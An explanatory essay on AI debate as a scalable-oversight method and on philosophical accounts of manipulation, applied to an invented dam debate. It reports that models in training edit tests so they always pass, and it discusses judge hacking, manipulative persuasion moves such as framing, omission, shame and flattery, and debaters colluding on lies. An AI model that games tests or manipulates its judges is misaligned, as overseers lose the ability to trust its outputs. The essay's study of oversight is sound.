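# Advocacy and manipulation in AI debate: where the line falls when debaters are rewarded for persuasion

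## How AI debate works and why winning means persuading a judge

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Two models argue over the answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which one wins. When developers use debate for training, the verdict also sets each model's reward, so the models become more likely to make the kind of argument that won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

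AI debate is meant to address a problem with how developers shape language models, which is largely by rating their output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. They can't perform others but can recognise when they go well (Irving and colleagues mention a robot doing a backflip). On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a person to find.

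*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. But if a second model points to a flaw in a few lines, a person can read those lines and decide fairly quickly whether the flaw is real. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and it already occurs in software. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), models in slightly misconfigured training environments often cheat, for instance by editing tests to always pass, and even an expert would struggle to judge the full output of an autonomous agent directly.

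### The game

The simplest version of the 2018 proposal has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. (The answers may be the same.)
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing every consideration for and against Bali. If both are strong, that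 line should be the one that decides the answer. Similarly, an amateur Go player can't evaluate a professional's move, but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals.

A mathematical version of this replaces the judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time (roughly, quickly) and outputs yes or no. If *H* answers a question *q* alone, it can handle the problems in the class P. If one model supplies an answer *x* for *H* to check, the condition for a yes becomes ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*), "there is an *x* that *H* accepts", and the class grows to NP. If an opponent may then give any reply *y*, the condition becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), which means Alice wins only with an *x* that survives every reply Bob could make. Each further turn adds another quantifier. With a polynomial number of turns, perfect play covers PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve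 with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. So a weak judge can, in theory, supervise far stronger players. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, and they acknowledge that it assumes a judge who is limited but free of error. It therefore leaves out the possibility that a judge could be frightened or flattered.

Irving and colleagues call the game zero-sum. In one variant, the judge gives Alice a score *a* between −1 and 1, and Bob gets −*a*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, use a constant-sum reward. They query a model judge eight times, then give Alice the share of votes she wins, *r*, and give Bob 1 − *r*. If Alice wins six votes, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The two schemes create the same incentives, since setting *a* = 2*r* − 1 turns one into the other, and in both a debater can gain only what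 its opponent loses.

In the original game, Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose what to argue for so that neither would have to lie. Many later experiments instead assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. The debater with the wrong answer then has to find real evidence that happens to support that answer, or else persuade the judge by some other means.

### The premise

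The proposal rests on one claim by Irving and colleagues: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, a debater who lies gives its opponent a way to win, so lying is no longer an advantage. Irving and colleagues then hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only its own), both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the claim about lying as empirical, so it could hold in some settings and fail in others, and later experiments have given mixed results.

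Later papers state the premise more broadly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) takes it to mean that the most successful strategies lead judges to good, informed decisions rather than tricking or confusing them. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a requirement that truthful arguments have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge.

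The broader wording matters because a debater can mislead without lying. In the 2018 paper's small experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. Neither program could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one could still choose pixels that made a 4 look like a 9. Being able to refute lies doesn't obviously help against this kind of selection, or at least countering it takes a different kind of reply.

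To refute the lie, Bob has to convince the judge that it is false. Irving and colleagues worry that nothing he says may help if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes. They suggest instructing the judge to punish misleading behaviour once the other debater has exposed it, but the judge still has to recognise that the exposure is correct.

### Judges, consultancy and the two uses of a verdict

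The judge in the 2018 proposal is a person. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, went further and used weaker language models in place of people throughout. However, when Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, showed debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to both people and weaker models, the two groups responded differently. What sways one kind of judge may therefore not sway the other.

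Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, a condition without an opponent, to find out what the opponent contributes to debate. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions. A coin toss decides whether the consultant is assigned the right answer or the wrong one, so a judge who always defers will be right half the time. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, which keeps the total amount of argument per round the same as in debate.

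Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a person who can't check the facts faces a single source that may be working against them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse can make consultancy an artificially weak baseline. They use open consultancy, where the model argues for its own answer. This is closer to how people ordinarily use chatbots. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation structured like a consultancy.

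People can use the verdict of a debate in two ways that are easy to confuse. A judge can use it to decide how to act, or developers can use it as a training signal that changes how the model behaves from then on. Irving and colleagues had training in mind. After training, the system can stop after step 2 and give its answer without a debate.

If the judge is only making a decision, a mistaken verdict affects only that decision. In training, as Elasky and colleagues note, endorsing a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer merely withholds a reward. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect random errors to average out over many debates. They are concerned about systematic errors, such as those caused by claims that play on human biases or emotions. For example, a judge who reliably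 gives way to flattery rewards debaters for using it.

Much of the experimental work, including the studies by Kenton and colleagues in 2024 and by Carro and colleagues, does not train the debaters and only measures how well judges do. The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues used debate as a training signal. A model wrote solutions to mathematics problems and also played the critic attacking them, while a weaker judge, which was no longer being trained, gave the verdicts. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

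### Why the reward is blind to the difference

Michael and colleagues scored their human debaters by log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the judge gives at the end of the debate that the debater's answer is right. A closing statement that raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.7 therefore adds log₂(0.7/0.4), or about 0.81 points. The debater gains the same amount whether the statement quotes the decisive passage or makes the judge feel foolish for doubting, because the score depends only on *p*.

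AI debate deliberately rewards debaters for persuading a judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) define one debater as more persuasive than another if judges pick its answer more than half the time, averaged over both assignments of sides. They count it as an advantage that this can be computed without knowing the right answer. If developers did know the right answers, they could reward those and skip the debate. The drawback is that truth affects the reward only through its effect on the judge.

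Irving and colleagues conceded that training a model to be maximally convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They considered rewarding honesty as well, but they had no prior definition of honesty to reward. And if both debaters could earn a bonus for seeming honest, the game would no longer be zero sum, and the two could collude on lies that fit together. They kept the purely adversarial reward and relied on each debater to expose the other's dishonesty. Julian Michael gave much the same answer in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, when an audience member asked whether rewarding good debaters would also reward manipulation. Michael called this a common worry and said that we have to rely on the other debater to point the problem out, perhaps with rules of engagement that the judge enforces.

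When the policing fails, the result is judge hacking, in which a debater learns to exploit systematic errors in the judge and wins more often without being right more often. Even a judge who seldom errs may not prevent this. Geoffrey Irving's later post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a judge who is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. If ε describes the questions people normally meet, trained debaters might steer the argument towards strange questions that the judge mostly gets wrong.

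Rewarding persuasion may still reward good reasons, if a good reason is usually the most effective thing a debater can say. The 2018 premise is that this holds when the debater faces a capable opponent.

### An unsafe dam

An invented case helps show the difference between reasons and tricks. A dam stands above a valley where 4,000 people live. The judge, a local official with no training in engineering, has to answer a factual question, whether the chance that the dam fails this winter is above 1 in 200, and a practical one, whether to move the residents. The best available estimate is 1 in 100, twice the threshold. That estimate is relevant to the practical question but doesn't settle it, because the official also has to weigh the harm a flood would do against the burden of moving everyone.

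One debater argues yes to both questions and the other argues no. In the course of the debate, one or other of them makes each of these moves:

1. The debater gives the risk figure, 1 in 100, along with an accurate and vivid account of a flood in the valley.
2. The debater gives the same account with no figure, and urges it as a reason to answer yes to the factual question.
3. The debater says there are "99 chances in 100 that it holds", in place of "1 chance in 100 that it fails".
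4. The debater knows of an inspection report on the dam and leaves it out.
5. The debater uses technical vocabulary that adds no information, such as "phreatic surface" for the water level inside the dam.
6. The debater says that a decent official would be ashamed to hesitate.
7. The debater praises the judge's independence of mind just before asking for the verdict.
8. The debater makes a fair comparison with an earlier dam failure, including the ways in which the two dams differ.

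The flood account, the appeal to shame and the earlier failure suit the debater who wants the residents moved, while "99 chances in 100" suits its opponent. Either side could use the other moves. If a model took the official's place and were polled eight times, as in Kenton and colleagues' work, its votes might split four to four before a debater's last turn and six to two in that debater's favour afterwards. The debater's reward would then rise from 0.5 to 0.75, whichever of the eight moves it used.

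## Definitions of manipulation that look at the target's reasoning

Developers who want to reward only some of the eight moves in the dam debate need an account of what makes a move manipulative. Philosophers have proposed several, and they usually start by distinguishing manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion. In *Manipulation*, Todd (2013) imagines two people who want Valerie's money, neither of whom manipulates her. Cody coerces her by saying "your money or your life", and Rick, a charity worker, uses rational persuasion by giving her moral reasons to donate. But not every other kind of influence is manipulation. A man who wears cologne on a date is neither threatening nor arguing, and most people wouldn't call him a manipulator.

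Most definitions of manipulation are about how the influence affects the target's reasoning. Others are about the influencer's state of mind, which raises separate problems when the influencer is a language model. Philosophers test a proposed definition by looking for cases that meet its conditions but aren't manipulation, or cases of manipulation that don't meet them. Robert Noggle, who defends his own definition, collects many of these cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026).

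### Bypassing reason

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes the dominant view as holding that manipulators intentionally bypass or subvert the rational capacities of the people they influence. The clearest case of bypassing reason is subliminal advertising as people commonly (and probably wrongly) imagine it, where a message nobody notices makes viewers go out and buy a Coke. But if bypassing reason has to work like that, hardly anything in ordinary life counts as manipulation. A guilt trip usually wouldn't count, because the person who gives in has thought about it first.

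A weaker version requires only that the target doesn't notice the influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people "aren't consciously aware of" and "couldn't easily become aware of". This definition fits misdirection, gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgment), and effects of wording well. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often if the surgeon says 90% of patients survive it than if the surgeon says 10% die. A patient who hears the survival rate knows the number, but probably doesn't know that the wording made a difference.

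Some manipulation is obvious, such as nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips. The philosopher Anne Barnhill points out that a person can know that someone is guilt-tripping them and still feel the guilt and act on it. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, add that if manipulation were hidden by definition, anyone who complained about an obviously manipulative advert would be making a conceptual mistake.

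Defenders can reply that an open guilt trip isn't manipulation. If the target can't resist it, it is coercion, and if they can but give in anyway, they have knowingly acted on a bad reason. This saves the definition, but only by excluding some of the most familiar examples of manipulation. Defenders can instead require only that the manipulator intends the influence to stay hidden, even if it doesn't. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators hide their aim rather than their influence, always projecting intentions that differ from their real ones. But a teenager who nags for a new phone is open about wanting it.

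Almost nothing in AI debate would count as manipulation under Belohrad's definition, because the judge knows from the start that each debater is arguing to win. But the judge may not know how a particular sentence is influencing them, so some arguments could still count as manipulation under the definition based on hidden influence.

Joseph Raz's definition doesn't require secrecy. He writes that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions", and on a simple reading this covers any non-rational influence on a decision. That includes guilt trips, but also much else. Graphic pictures of what smoking does can change a smoker's mind without telling them anything new, and they aren't obviously manipulative. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks people to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end, which may influence them more through feeling than fact. The simple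 reading also covers a man who wears cologne on a date. Todd suggests two reasons not to count this as manipulation: the man isn't using any special knowledge of his date's psychology, and both of them know the sort of thing people do before dates, so the date could have taken precautions.

A natural repair is to count some emotional responses as rational. There is reason to do this apart from saving the definition, since anger at an injustice seems reasonable. But then someone has to say which appeals to emotion are rational, and Noggle objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

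### Interfering with the response to reasons

Other definitions assume that the target is reasoning and focus on whether the influence makes that reasoning worse. Jason Hanna defines manipulation (or at least some of it) as the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". Gorin (2018) describes it as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and adds that it may leave the target's rationality intact. Massimo Renzo (2025) says that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action, so as to make them fall short, either by failing to do what they have reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason.

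These definitions need not count the smoking pictures as manipulation. If the pictures help the smoker appreciate a danger they already had reason to avoid, they improve the smoker's response to reasons. Renzo's clause about wrong reasons can also apply when the target makes the right decision. Suppose the official above the valley ought to move the residents, but does so only because a debater has made hesitation feel shameful. Because they acted to escape an unpleasant feeling, the debater may still have manipulated the official on Renzo's definition.

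The main difficulty is deciding which reasons count. Gorin distinguishes a narrow sense of reasoning well, which takes a person's information, beliefs and preferences as given, from a broad sense, which includes all the reasons there objectively are. If a debater leaves out the inspection report, the official may reason impeccably in the narrow sense from everything said in the debate, yet fail in the broad sense to respond to the reasons the report contains. A defender of such a definition can choose the broad sense, but then almost any advocate who leaves out a relevant fact could count as manipulative. Moral and prudential reasons can also differ. A remark about the official's reputation may point to a real reason concerning the official's career while distracting from the people in the valley.

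Gorin also describes a case in which nobody's reasoning suffers. A politician who doesn't care about the environment discovers that the voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins office. The politician was only using the voters. Jongepier and Klenk think this looks like manipulation, and if it is, no definition based on damage to reasoning can be complete. The case is awkward for AI debate, where a debater may argue well for a side that someone else assigned. The most likely solution is that the voters were led to expect sincerity, whereas a judge who knows how the sides were chosen was not.

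### Trickery

Robert Goodin argued in 1980 that manipulation is inherently deceptive. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, extends the idea from false beliefs to other faulty states of mind. He pictures the manipulator adjusting a person's psychological levers away from their ideal settings, and defines manipulative action as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms". The norms are roughly these:

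- Beliefs should be true.
- A person should attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to the matter at hand.
- Desires should match the person's beliefs about what there is most reason to do.
- Emotions should rest on true beliefs, suit the situation, and draw attention to what matters most in it.

The best case for this account is Iago in *Othello*. Iago calls Othello's attention to red herrings, such as a misplaced handkerchief, and drops hints until Othello believes that Desdemona has been unfaithful. He then encourages a jealousy that would be appropriate only if the belief were true. The norm about attention also covers omissions, as when a charity's fundraisers don't mention that a very high share of donations goes to overheads and large salaries.

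The norm for emotions lets Noggle count some open influence as manipulation. For example, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat. Hansel chose last time, but he sulks because Gretel wants Lebanese food. Gretel already knows that he would prefer Chinese, so his sulking need not change any of her beliefs. He is playing on her sympathy so that his preference gets more weight than their agreement gives it.

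Defenders of the account disagree about who sets the standard. Noggle and Claudia Mills, who describes manipulators as passing off bad reasons as good ones, go by what the influencer takes to be false, irrelevant or inappropriate. This keeps the parallel with lying, since a person who sincerely passes on a falsehood isn't a liar. Hanna prefers an objective standard. Suppose a debater believes the dam's risk is 1 in 10, when the best estimate is 1 in 100, and stirs up fear to match. This is manipulation by Hanna's standard but not by Noggle's. An objective standard suits AI debate in one way, because nobody has to find out what the model believes. But applying it requires knowing how afraid the official ought to be, which is what people hold the debate to find out.

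Barnhill's 2014 definition is close to Noggle's but adds a condition about self-interest. On her account, manipulation directly influences someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals, in ways that are typically, or in the circumstances probably, against that person's self-interest. This condition makes sense when a salesman manipulates a customer, but it fits less well when the target is a judge, who often decides on behalf of other people. If the official makes the wrong decision about the dam, most of the harm falls on the 4,000 residents.

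Noggle concedes that no procedure determines what is relevant, and that reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. Pressure is a more serious problem. Noggle's treatment of sulking works when the sulker plays on sympathy, but sulking can also be a threat. If a friend will be unbearable for a week unless you give in, you have a real reason to give in, and you may be thinking clearly when you do. Jongepier and Klenk object that emotional blackmail relies on the target's being responsive to reasons. A defender could add norms about how people should treat each other, but the list would keep growing, and the new norms would apply to the manipulator rather than to the target's state of mind.

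### Pressure

*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, classifies influence by how much pressure it puts on the target. Rational persuasion applies none, coercion is at the other end of the scale, and manipulation falls in between. In one example, a physician makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is the best course. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult, and the patient agrees for the sake of a better relationship with the doctor. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say that influence becomes coercion when it uses incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist.

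The strongest cases for the pressure account are nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which the trickery account has trouble explaining. Misdirection is the counterexample, since Iago can plant a handkerchief without putting any pressure on Othello. Most supporters of the pressure account can easily answer this objection, because they claim only that non-coercive pressure is enough for manipulation and leave open that there are other kinds.

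Any pressure a debater applies has to work through something the judge already cares about, such as being a decent official or not looking foolish. A debater has no friendship to withdraw, and it can't make the judge's life harder by withdrawing care, as a physician can with a patient.

### Attempts at unity

In 1978 Joel Rudinow proposed a definition that covers both trickery and pressure. On his account, manipulation is influencing someone's behaviour by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. He had first listed pressure as a third route, but decided that it is manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist, so he did not need to list it separately.

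This covers most of the standard examples, but it doesn't explain why one word should apply to two such different things. Todd also doubts that deceiving people to redirect them is always manipulation. A man at a fork in the road gets a dollar for every car that ends up in Minsk, so he tells drivers bound for Pinsk that an accident has closed their road. When they find out, they will probably feel duped, but not manipulated. Todd suspects that manipulation requires some special knowledge of the target's situation or psychology, while this man relies only on people's general readiness to believe strangers. Noggle, by contrast, counts every lie as manipulative. A debater could meet Todd's condition without anyone telling it about the judge, since training against one judge rewards whatever works on that judge.

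Patricia Greenspan proposes that manipulation mixes coercion and deception, with "a foot in both." But some manipulation seems to involve only one of them, such as peer pressure in which nobody exaggerates anything.

Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) identifies mistakes as the common element in trickery and pressure. Trickery leads the target to adopt a faulty state of mind. Pressure, in Noggle's view, leads the target into an akratic choice, one that goes against the target's own judgment of what is best. This fits nagging rather well, since a nagged parent may know that a new phone is a bad idea and buy it anyway to get some peace.

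Shlomo Cohen, in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025), questions whether pressure works through weakness of will. In emotional blackmail, for example, a person who gives in to keep a friendship may have reasonably decided that the friendship is worth more than getting their way. Noggle could answer that this person has accepted a bad bargain and has not been manipulated. But defenders of the hidden-influence view give the same kind of answer about guilt trips, and it has the same drawback here.

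### A cluster without a sharp boundary

Attempts to define manipulation may keep failing because no definition exists. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness". It is connected with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses and several other features, but no single one is necessary or sufficient.

Cohen develops this into a fuller theory. To see an influence as manipulation, he argues, is to find it apt to compare it with operating a mechanism. How apt the comparison is depends on a cluster of features:

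- the influencer intends to influence the target in this mechanical way;
- the influence works by getting into the target's head;
- it exploits psychological vulnerabilities;
- it isn't transparent;
- it has effects the target doesn't want;
- it departs from what people would expect in the situation.

An influence can have more or fewer of these features, and most of them come in degrees, so influences range from clearly manipulative to clearly non-manipulative with no sharp boundary between the two.

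The counterexamples to the other accounts are the best evidence for this view. But as Jongepier and Klenk note, if all cases of manipulation have no feature in common, there can't be one moral reason against all of them. The view also makes rules harder to write, because two people could agree about every feature of a debater's speech and still disagree about whether it has gone far enough to deserve a penalty. Supporters can reply that many useful concepts are like this. Jongepier and Klenk borrow a comparison from Sophie Grace Chappell, who points out that nobody can give necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mountain, yet geologists and climbers manage without them. Some philosophers go further and doubt that practical work needs a definition at all.

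### The dam debate under each definition

The table applies the definitions to the eight moves, assuming that the inspection report bears on the risk and that the debater knows it does. The last column shows roughly how closely each move resembles clear cases of manipulation, using Cohen's features. Rudinow's definition, which covers deception and anything aimed at a supposed weakness of the official, has no column.

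| Move | Hidden influence | Non-rational influence | Interference with reasons | Trickery | Pressure | Resemblance to clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk figure with a vivid, accurate flood account | No | Yes | No | No | No | Slight |
| 2. Flood account alone, as a reason to think the risk is high | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Strong |
| 3. "99 chances in 100 that it holds" | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends | No | Some |
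| 4. Leaving out the inspection report | Yes | No | Depends | Yes | No | Some |
| 5. Technical vocabulary that adds nothing | Depends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Some |
| 6. "A decent official would be ashamed to hesitate" | No | Yes | Depends | Depends | Yes | Strong |
| 7. Praise just before the verdict | Depends | Yes | Yes | Depends | No | Some |
| 8. Fair comparison with an earlier failure | No | No | No | No | No | None |

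None of the eight moves contains a false statement of fact, so a rule against lying would not prohibit any of them. The 2018 premise about refuting lies also does not directly apply to them.

The first two moves use the same description of the flood. If all non-rational influence counts as manipulation, both moves are manipulative, and a debater would be penalised for helping the official grasp what a flood would be like. The definitions based on reasons and on trickery separate the two moves, because the damage a flood would do matters to whether the residents should move but has no bearing on how likely the dam is to fail. The second move also leads the official to the correct answer, since a risk of 1 in 100 is above the threshold, so it would pass a test based only on the accuracy of verdicts. It is still manipulative under Noggle's norm about attention, and also under Renzo's clause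 about wrong reasons if one stretches "reasons for action" to include reasons for belief.

Whether "99 chances in 100 that it holds" counts as manipulation under these definitions depends on how the official reasons about it. A 99 in 100 chance of holding is a 2 in 200 chance of failure, which is above the threshold of 1 in 200. An official who does this conversion loses nothing from the wording, but one who doesn't may be reassured by the large number and vote no.

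Whether omitting the report is manipulative depends on what the official expects, as well as on the choice between narrow and broad reasons. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that people can manipulate by giving good arguments. In the cases he calls rational manipulation, the persuader sincerely believes the conclusion but deliberately suppresses a true fact that the listener might take as evidence against it. One of his conditions is that the listener has no compelling reason to expect this suppression. A judge in an openly adversarial debate has such a reason, and can look for the missing evidence elsewhere or wait for the other side to supply it. So the omission would not be rational manipulation in Breakey's sense, though he allows that it might be wrong for other reasons. The same omission by an adviser who seemed neutral would be a much clearer case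 of rational manipulation.

The accounts in the table differ most on the appeal to shame. It is entirely open, so it is not manipulation under the hidden-influence test, but it is the clearest example of pressure in the list. Under the trickery account, whether it is manipulative depends on whether the shame would be appropriate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle allows that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if what they prefer to do is seriously immoral. If the debate has already established that moving the residents is cheap and safe, an official who still hesitates might have something to be ashamed of, but the shame would still not be evidence about the state of the dam.

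The technical vocabulary and the praise are harder to classify because the answer depends on the details. The term "phreatic surface" creates an impression of expertise without asserting anything, a technique Noggle lists, and it becomes pressure if the official is too embarrassed to ask what it means. The praise might be deserved, and charm is a recognised problem for the trickery account because it needn't involve a false belief. The main reason for suspicion here is the timing.

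### Why manipulation is wrong

Calling a move manipulative usually implies that there is something wrong with it, but Allen Wood argues against making wrongness part of the definition. If "manipulation" just means wrongful influence, developers who are told that a closing speech was wrong because it was manipulative still don't know why it was wrong.

Few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong whatever the circumstances. The usual counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb in a city. On one moderate view, manipulation is always wrong to some degree (pro tanto wrong), but saving lives can outweigh that wrong. On another, it is only presumptively wrong, and a case like this cancels the presumption. If an honest method would have worked as well, the interrogator has a moral reason to prefer it only on the first view.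 Marcia Baron combines the two views, holding that some settings cancel the presumption and that elsewhere manipulation is wrong to a degree that other considerations may outweigh. Feints in sport and plays that work on the audience's emotions are plausible examples of cases where the presumption is cancelled.

Cohen thinks even a presumption against manipulation is too strong. He argues that manipulation is "not even typically bad" and only seems so because people think of extreme examples. He counts calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means to keep a conversation going smoothly as manipulation, and he considers such acts essential to getting along. Part of this disagreement is about how broadly to define the word. A broader definition includes more harmless cases, and someone who used a narrower one could agree with Cohen that those cases are harmless without calling them manipulation.

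People agree less about what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong. Harm is the simplest answer and often part of it, but people also object to manipulation that benefits its target. Showing that citizens are better off doesn't settle whether governments may steer them towards healthier choices. In AI debate, much of the harm falls on people other than the judge, including the valley's residents and anyone who later relies on a model that learned from the verdict.

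Many philosophers think manipulation is wrong because it takes away autonomy. Susser and colleagues regard the challenge to autonomy as a deeper harm than any economic loss. Sarah Buss objects that manipulators typically let their targets make their own choices, and count on them to do so. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that a person can be fully autonomous while being manipulated. Manipulation might even support autonomy. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. The friend has helped her keep to her own decision, though an honest way of helping would have been better. Defenders of the autonomy view can say that the tactic undermined her autonomy for a moment but strengthened it overall.

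On a third view, which draws on Kant, the manipulator treats a person as a thing to operate. Mills says manipulators are interested in reasons as "causal levers" and will use a bad reason if it works. In Renzo's version, manipulators turn people's ability to respond to reasons against them. *Evaluating Manipulation*, a 2025 abstract, adds a ground based on welfare.

According to *Evaluating Manipulation*, manipulators replace the choices of the people whose lives are at stake with the choices of outsiders, who probably know less about those people's situation. This argument applies poorly to AI debate, where the debaters are supposed to know more than the judge. The arguments from autonomy and from respect apply to human judges, but they apply much less when the judge is a weaker language model, unless such a model can be wronged. The harm to people who rely on the verdict is the same whether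 the judge is a human or a model.

Sophie Gibert argues in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023) that manipulation is wrong if, only if, and because it infringes some other right that the target has against interference. She supports this with cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse but, she thinks, does nothing wrong. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the sweaters and ties will seem cheap afterwards. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, hoping for a reckless shot. A lawyer picks an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man because the jury will like him.

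Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that the ethics of such tactics is disputed, so Gibert's intuitions about them don't settle much. He also challenges her explanation of a case in which Molly truthfully tells Tom that their friend Sue has only ever dated tall men. Tom isn't tall, and Molly hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested, leaving him free for Molly. Gibert says Molly wrongs Tom because he has a right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc, since Gibert offers no general theory of which rights against interference people have, and it is hard to see why they would have a right against being misled but not against being manipulated.

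Parmer holds that manipulation is wrong by default, but that the conventions of a competition can make an exception when they serve a shared good, such as knowledge or enjoyment. Basketball players, for example, accept taunts as part of a game they all value. In AI debate, the shared good is that the judge gets the answer right more often. On Parmer's account, a convention could therefore excuse one-sided argument that serves this purpose, but it would be hard to excuse flattery that only wins votes.

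## Whether a debater can manipulate without intending to

Suppose the debater who praises the official's independence of mind just before asking for the verdict is a language model. It may have no plan to mislead anyone. Perhaps praise at that point in a debate tended to win during training, so the model now produces it more often. Most of the definitions that look at the target's reasoning contain a word such as "attempt" or "intentionally", and it isn't obvious that those words apply to the model. Other accounts look mainly at the influencer's attitude. Some of these require so little that a machine might qualify quite easily, even though a focus on attitude seems to exclude machines.

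### Manipulation as an attitude

According to Claudia Mills's 1995 account, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manipulator must know that the reasons they use as "causal levers" are bad. A debater could use reasons this way without meeting that requirement, for instance by repeating a comparison that has won before while having no view on whether it is a good one.

Marcia Baron described manipulativeness in 2003 as a vice of excess in Aristotle's sense. The manipulative person tries too hard, or in the wrong way, to influence others. Someone with the opposite vice won't speak up even when a drunk friend is about to drive home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a person who keeps offering good arguments after being told to stop also goes to excess, but doesn't manipulate. The account is also awkward to apply to a debater. Its whole job is to influence the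 judge, so it makes little sense to ask whether it tries too hard, and we can only ask whether it influences the judge in the wrong way.

Baron's later account, from 2014, is about single acts. Baron says that manipulation combines the aim of getting someone to do what one wants with "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal", and that the manipulator need not be aware of having this aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, although she has no conscious intention of doing so. Manne even thinks that people can behave manipulatively while consciously trying not to. Someone who believes that manipulation requires a conscious plan can deny that Joan manipulates anybody, but this is harder to say about small children, who often seem manipulative before they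 can make complicated plans.

Michael Klenk's *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless* (2022) asks for even less. On Klenk's definition, M acts manipulatively towards S if and only if:

- M aims, by some method, to get S to do, think or feel something; and
- M disregards whether the method reveals to S any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

The second condition is about the method, and M can meet it even if S has excellent reasons. A cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level may be right that the students ought to eat it, but its position doesn't show them why, and the manager would have put it there whether or not it did. Klenk's rough test is whether the influencer would have chosen the same method even if it hadn't revealed any reasons. The closest comparison is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, talk by someone who doesn't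 care whether it is true.

According to Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, a picture or a display of emotion can reveal reasons, just as an argument can, if it helps people recognise their reasons and respond to them. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) replaces "carelessness" with "indifference" because the older word suggested that manipulators are lazy. Iago takes great care over his scheme, but he is indifferent to whether it shows Othello any real reasons.

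### What to say about machines

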